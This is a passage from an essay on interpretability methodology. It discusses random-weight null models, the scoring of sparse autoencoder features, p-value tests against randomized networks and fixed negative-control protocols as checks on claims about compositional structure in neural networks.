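The salmon analogy has limits. Bennett and colleagues' fish had no relevant brain activity, so it resembles the random system, and correcting for multiple tests was enough. But a network with random weights may resemble the additive system, whose structure is real and survives every statistical correction. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the sparse structure of the input is a basic form of computation, which an autoencoder might describe faithfully. Méloux and colleagues likewise warn that the layers that failed their part-of-speech test still contain the information, even though the test did not support the claim that those layers computed it.

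When a null scores as high as a trained network, the scoring method may also be at fault. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the random-transformer results, one researcher argues that features responding to a single word are the easiest to describe, so the scoring method gives random models credit for them. The same researcher had found features in a trained model that track a word's position in the text, and would not expect them in a random one. On this view, the experiment discredits the scoring method but not the features of trained models. That reading is fair, but it doesn't support a claim that rests on the score alone.

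The p-value that Méloux and colleagues recommend tests the hypothesis that the network under study is another draw from the randomized family. That hypothesis is implausible for a trained network, which has larger weights in some layers and a different mean vector. Either difference could produce a significant result without any compositional structure, so the test is informative only to the extent that the randomized networks match the trained one on such properties.

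Researchers who can choose among nulls can also run several and report the one that makes their result look best. Méloux and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't prevent a self-serving choice and ask only that researchers declare their choice. Stating the claim and its null before seeing any scores would be a stronger safeguard.

Requiring every claim about compositionality to pass the same fixed series of controls can reject true claims. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* uses such a series, which suits its question of whether pretraining helps. A model must beat strong hand-designed features, show a reliable margin, have no overlap between its training and test data, and then beat both a matched random initialization and shuffled labels. The additive system would fail the comparison with random weights, even though the claim that its vectors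 are additive is true.
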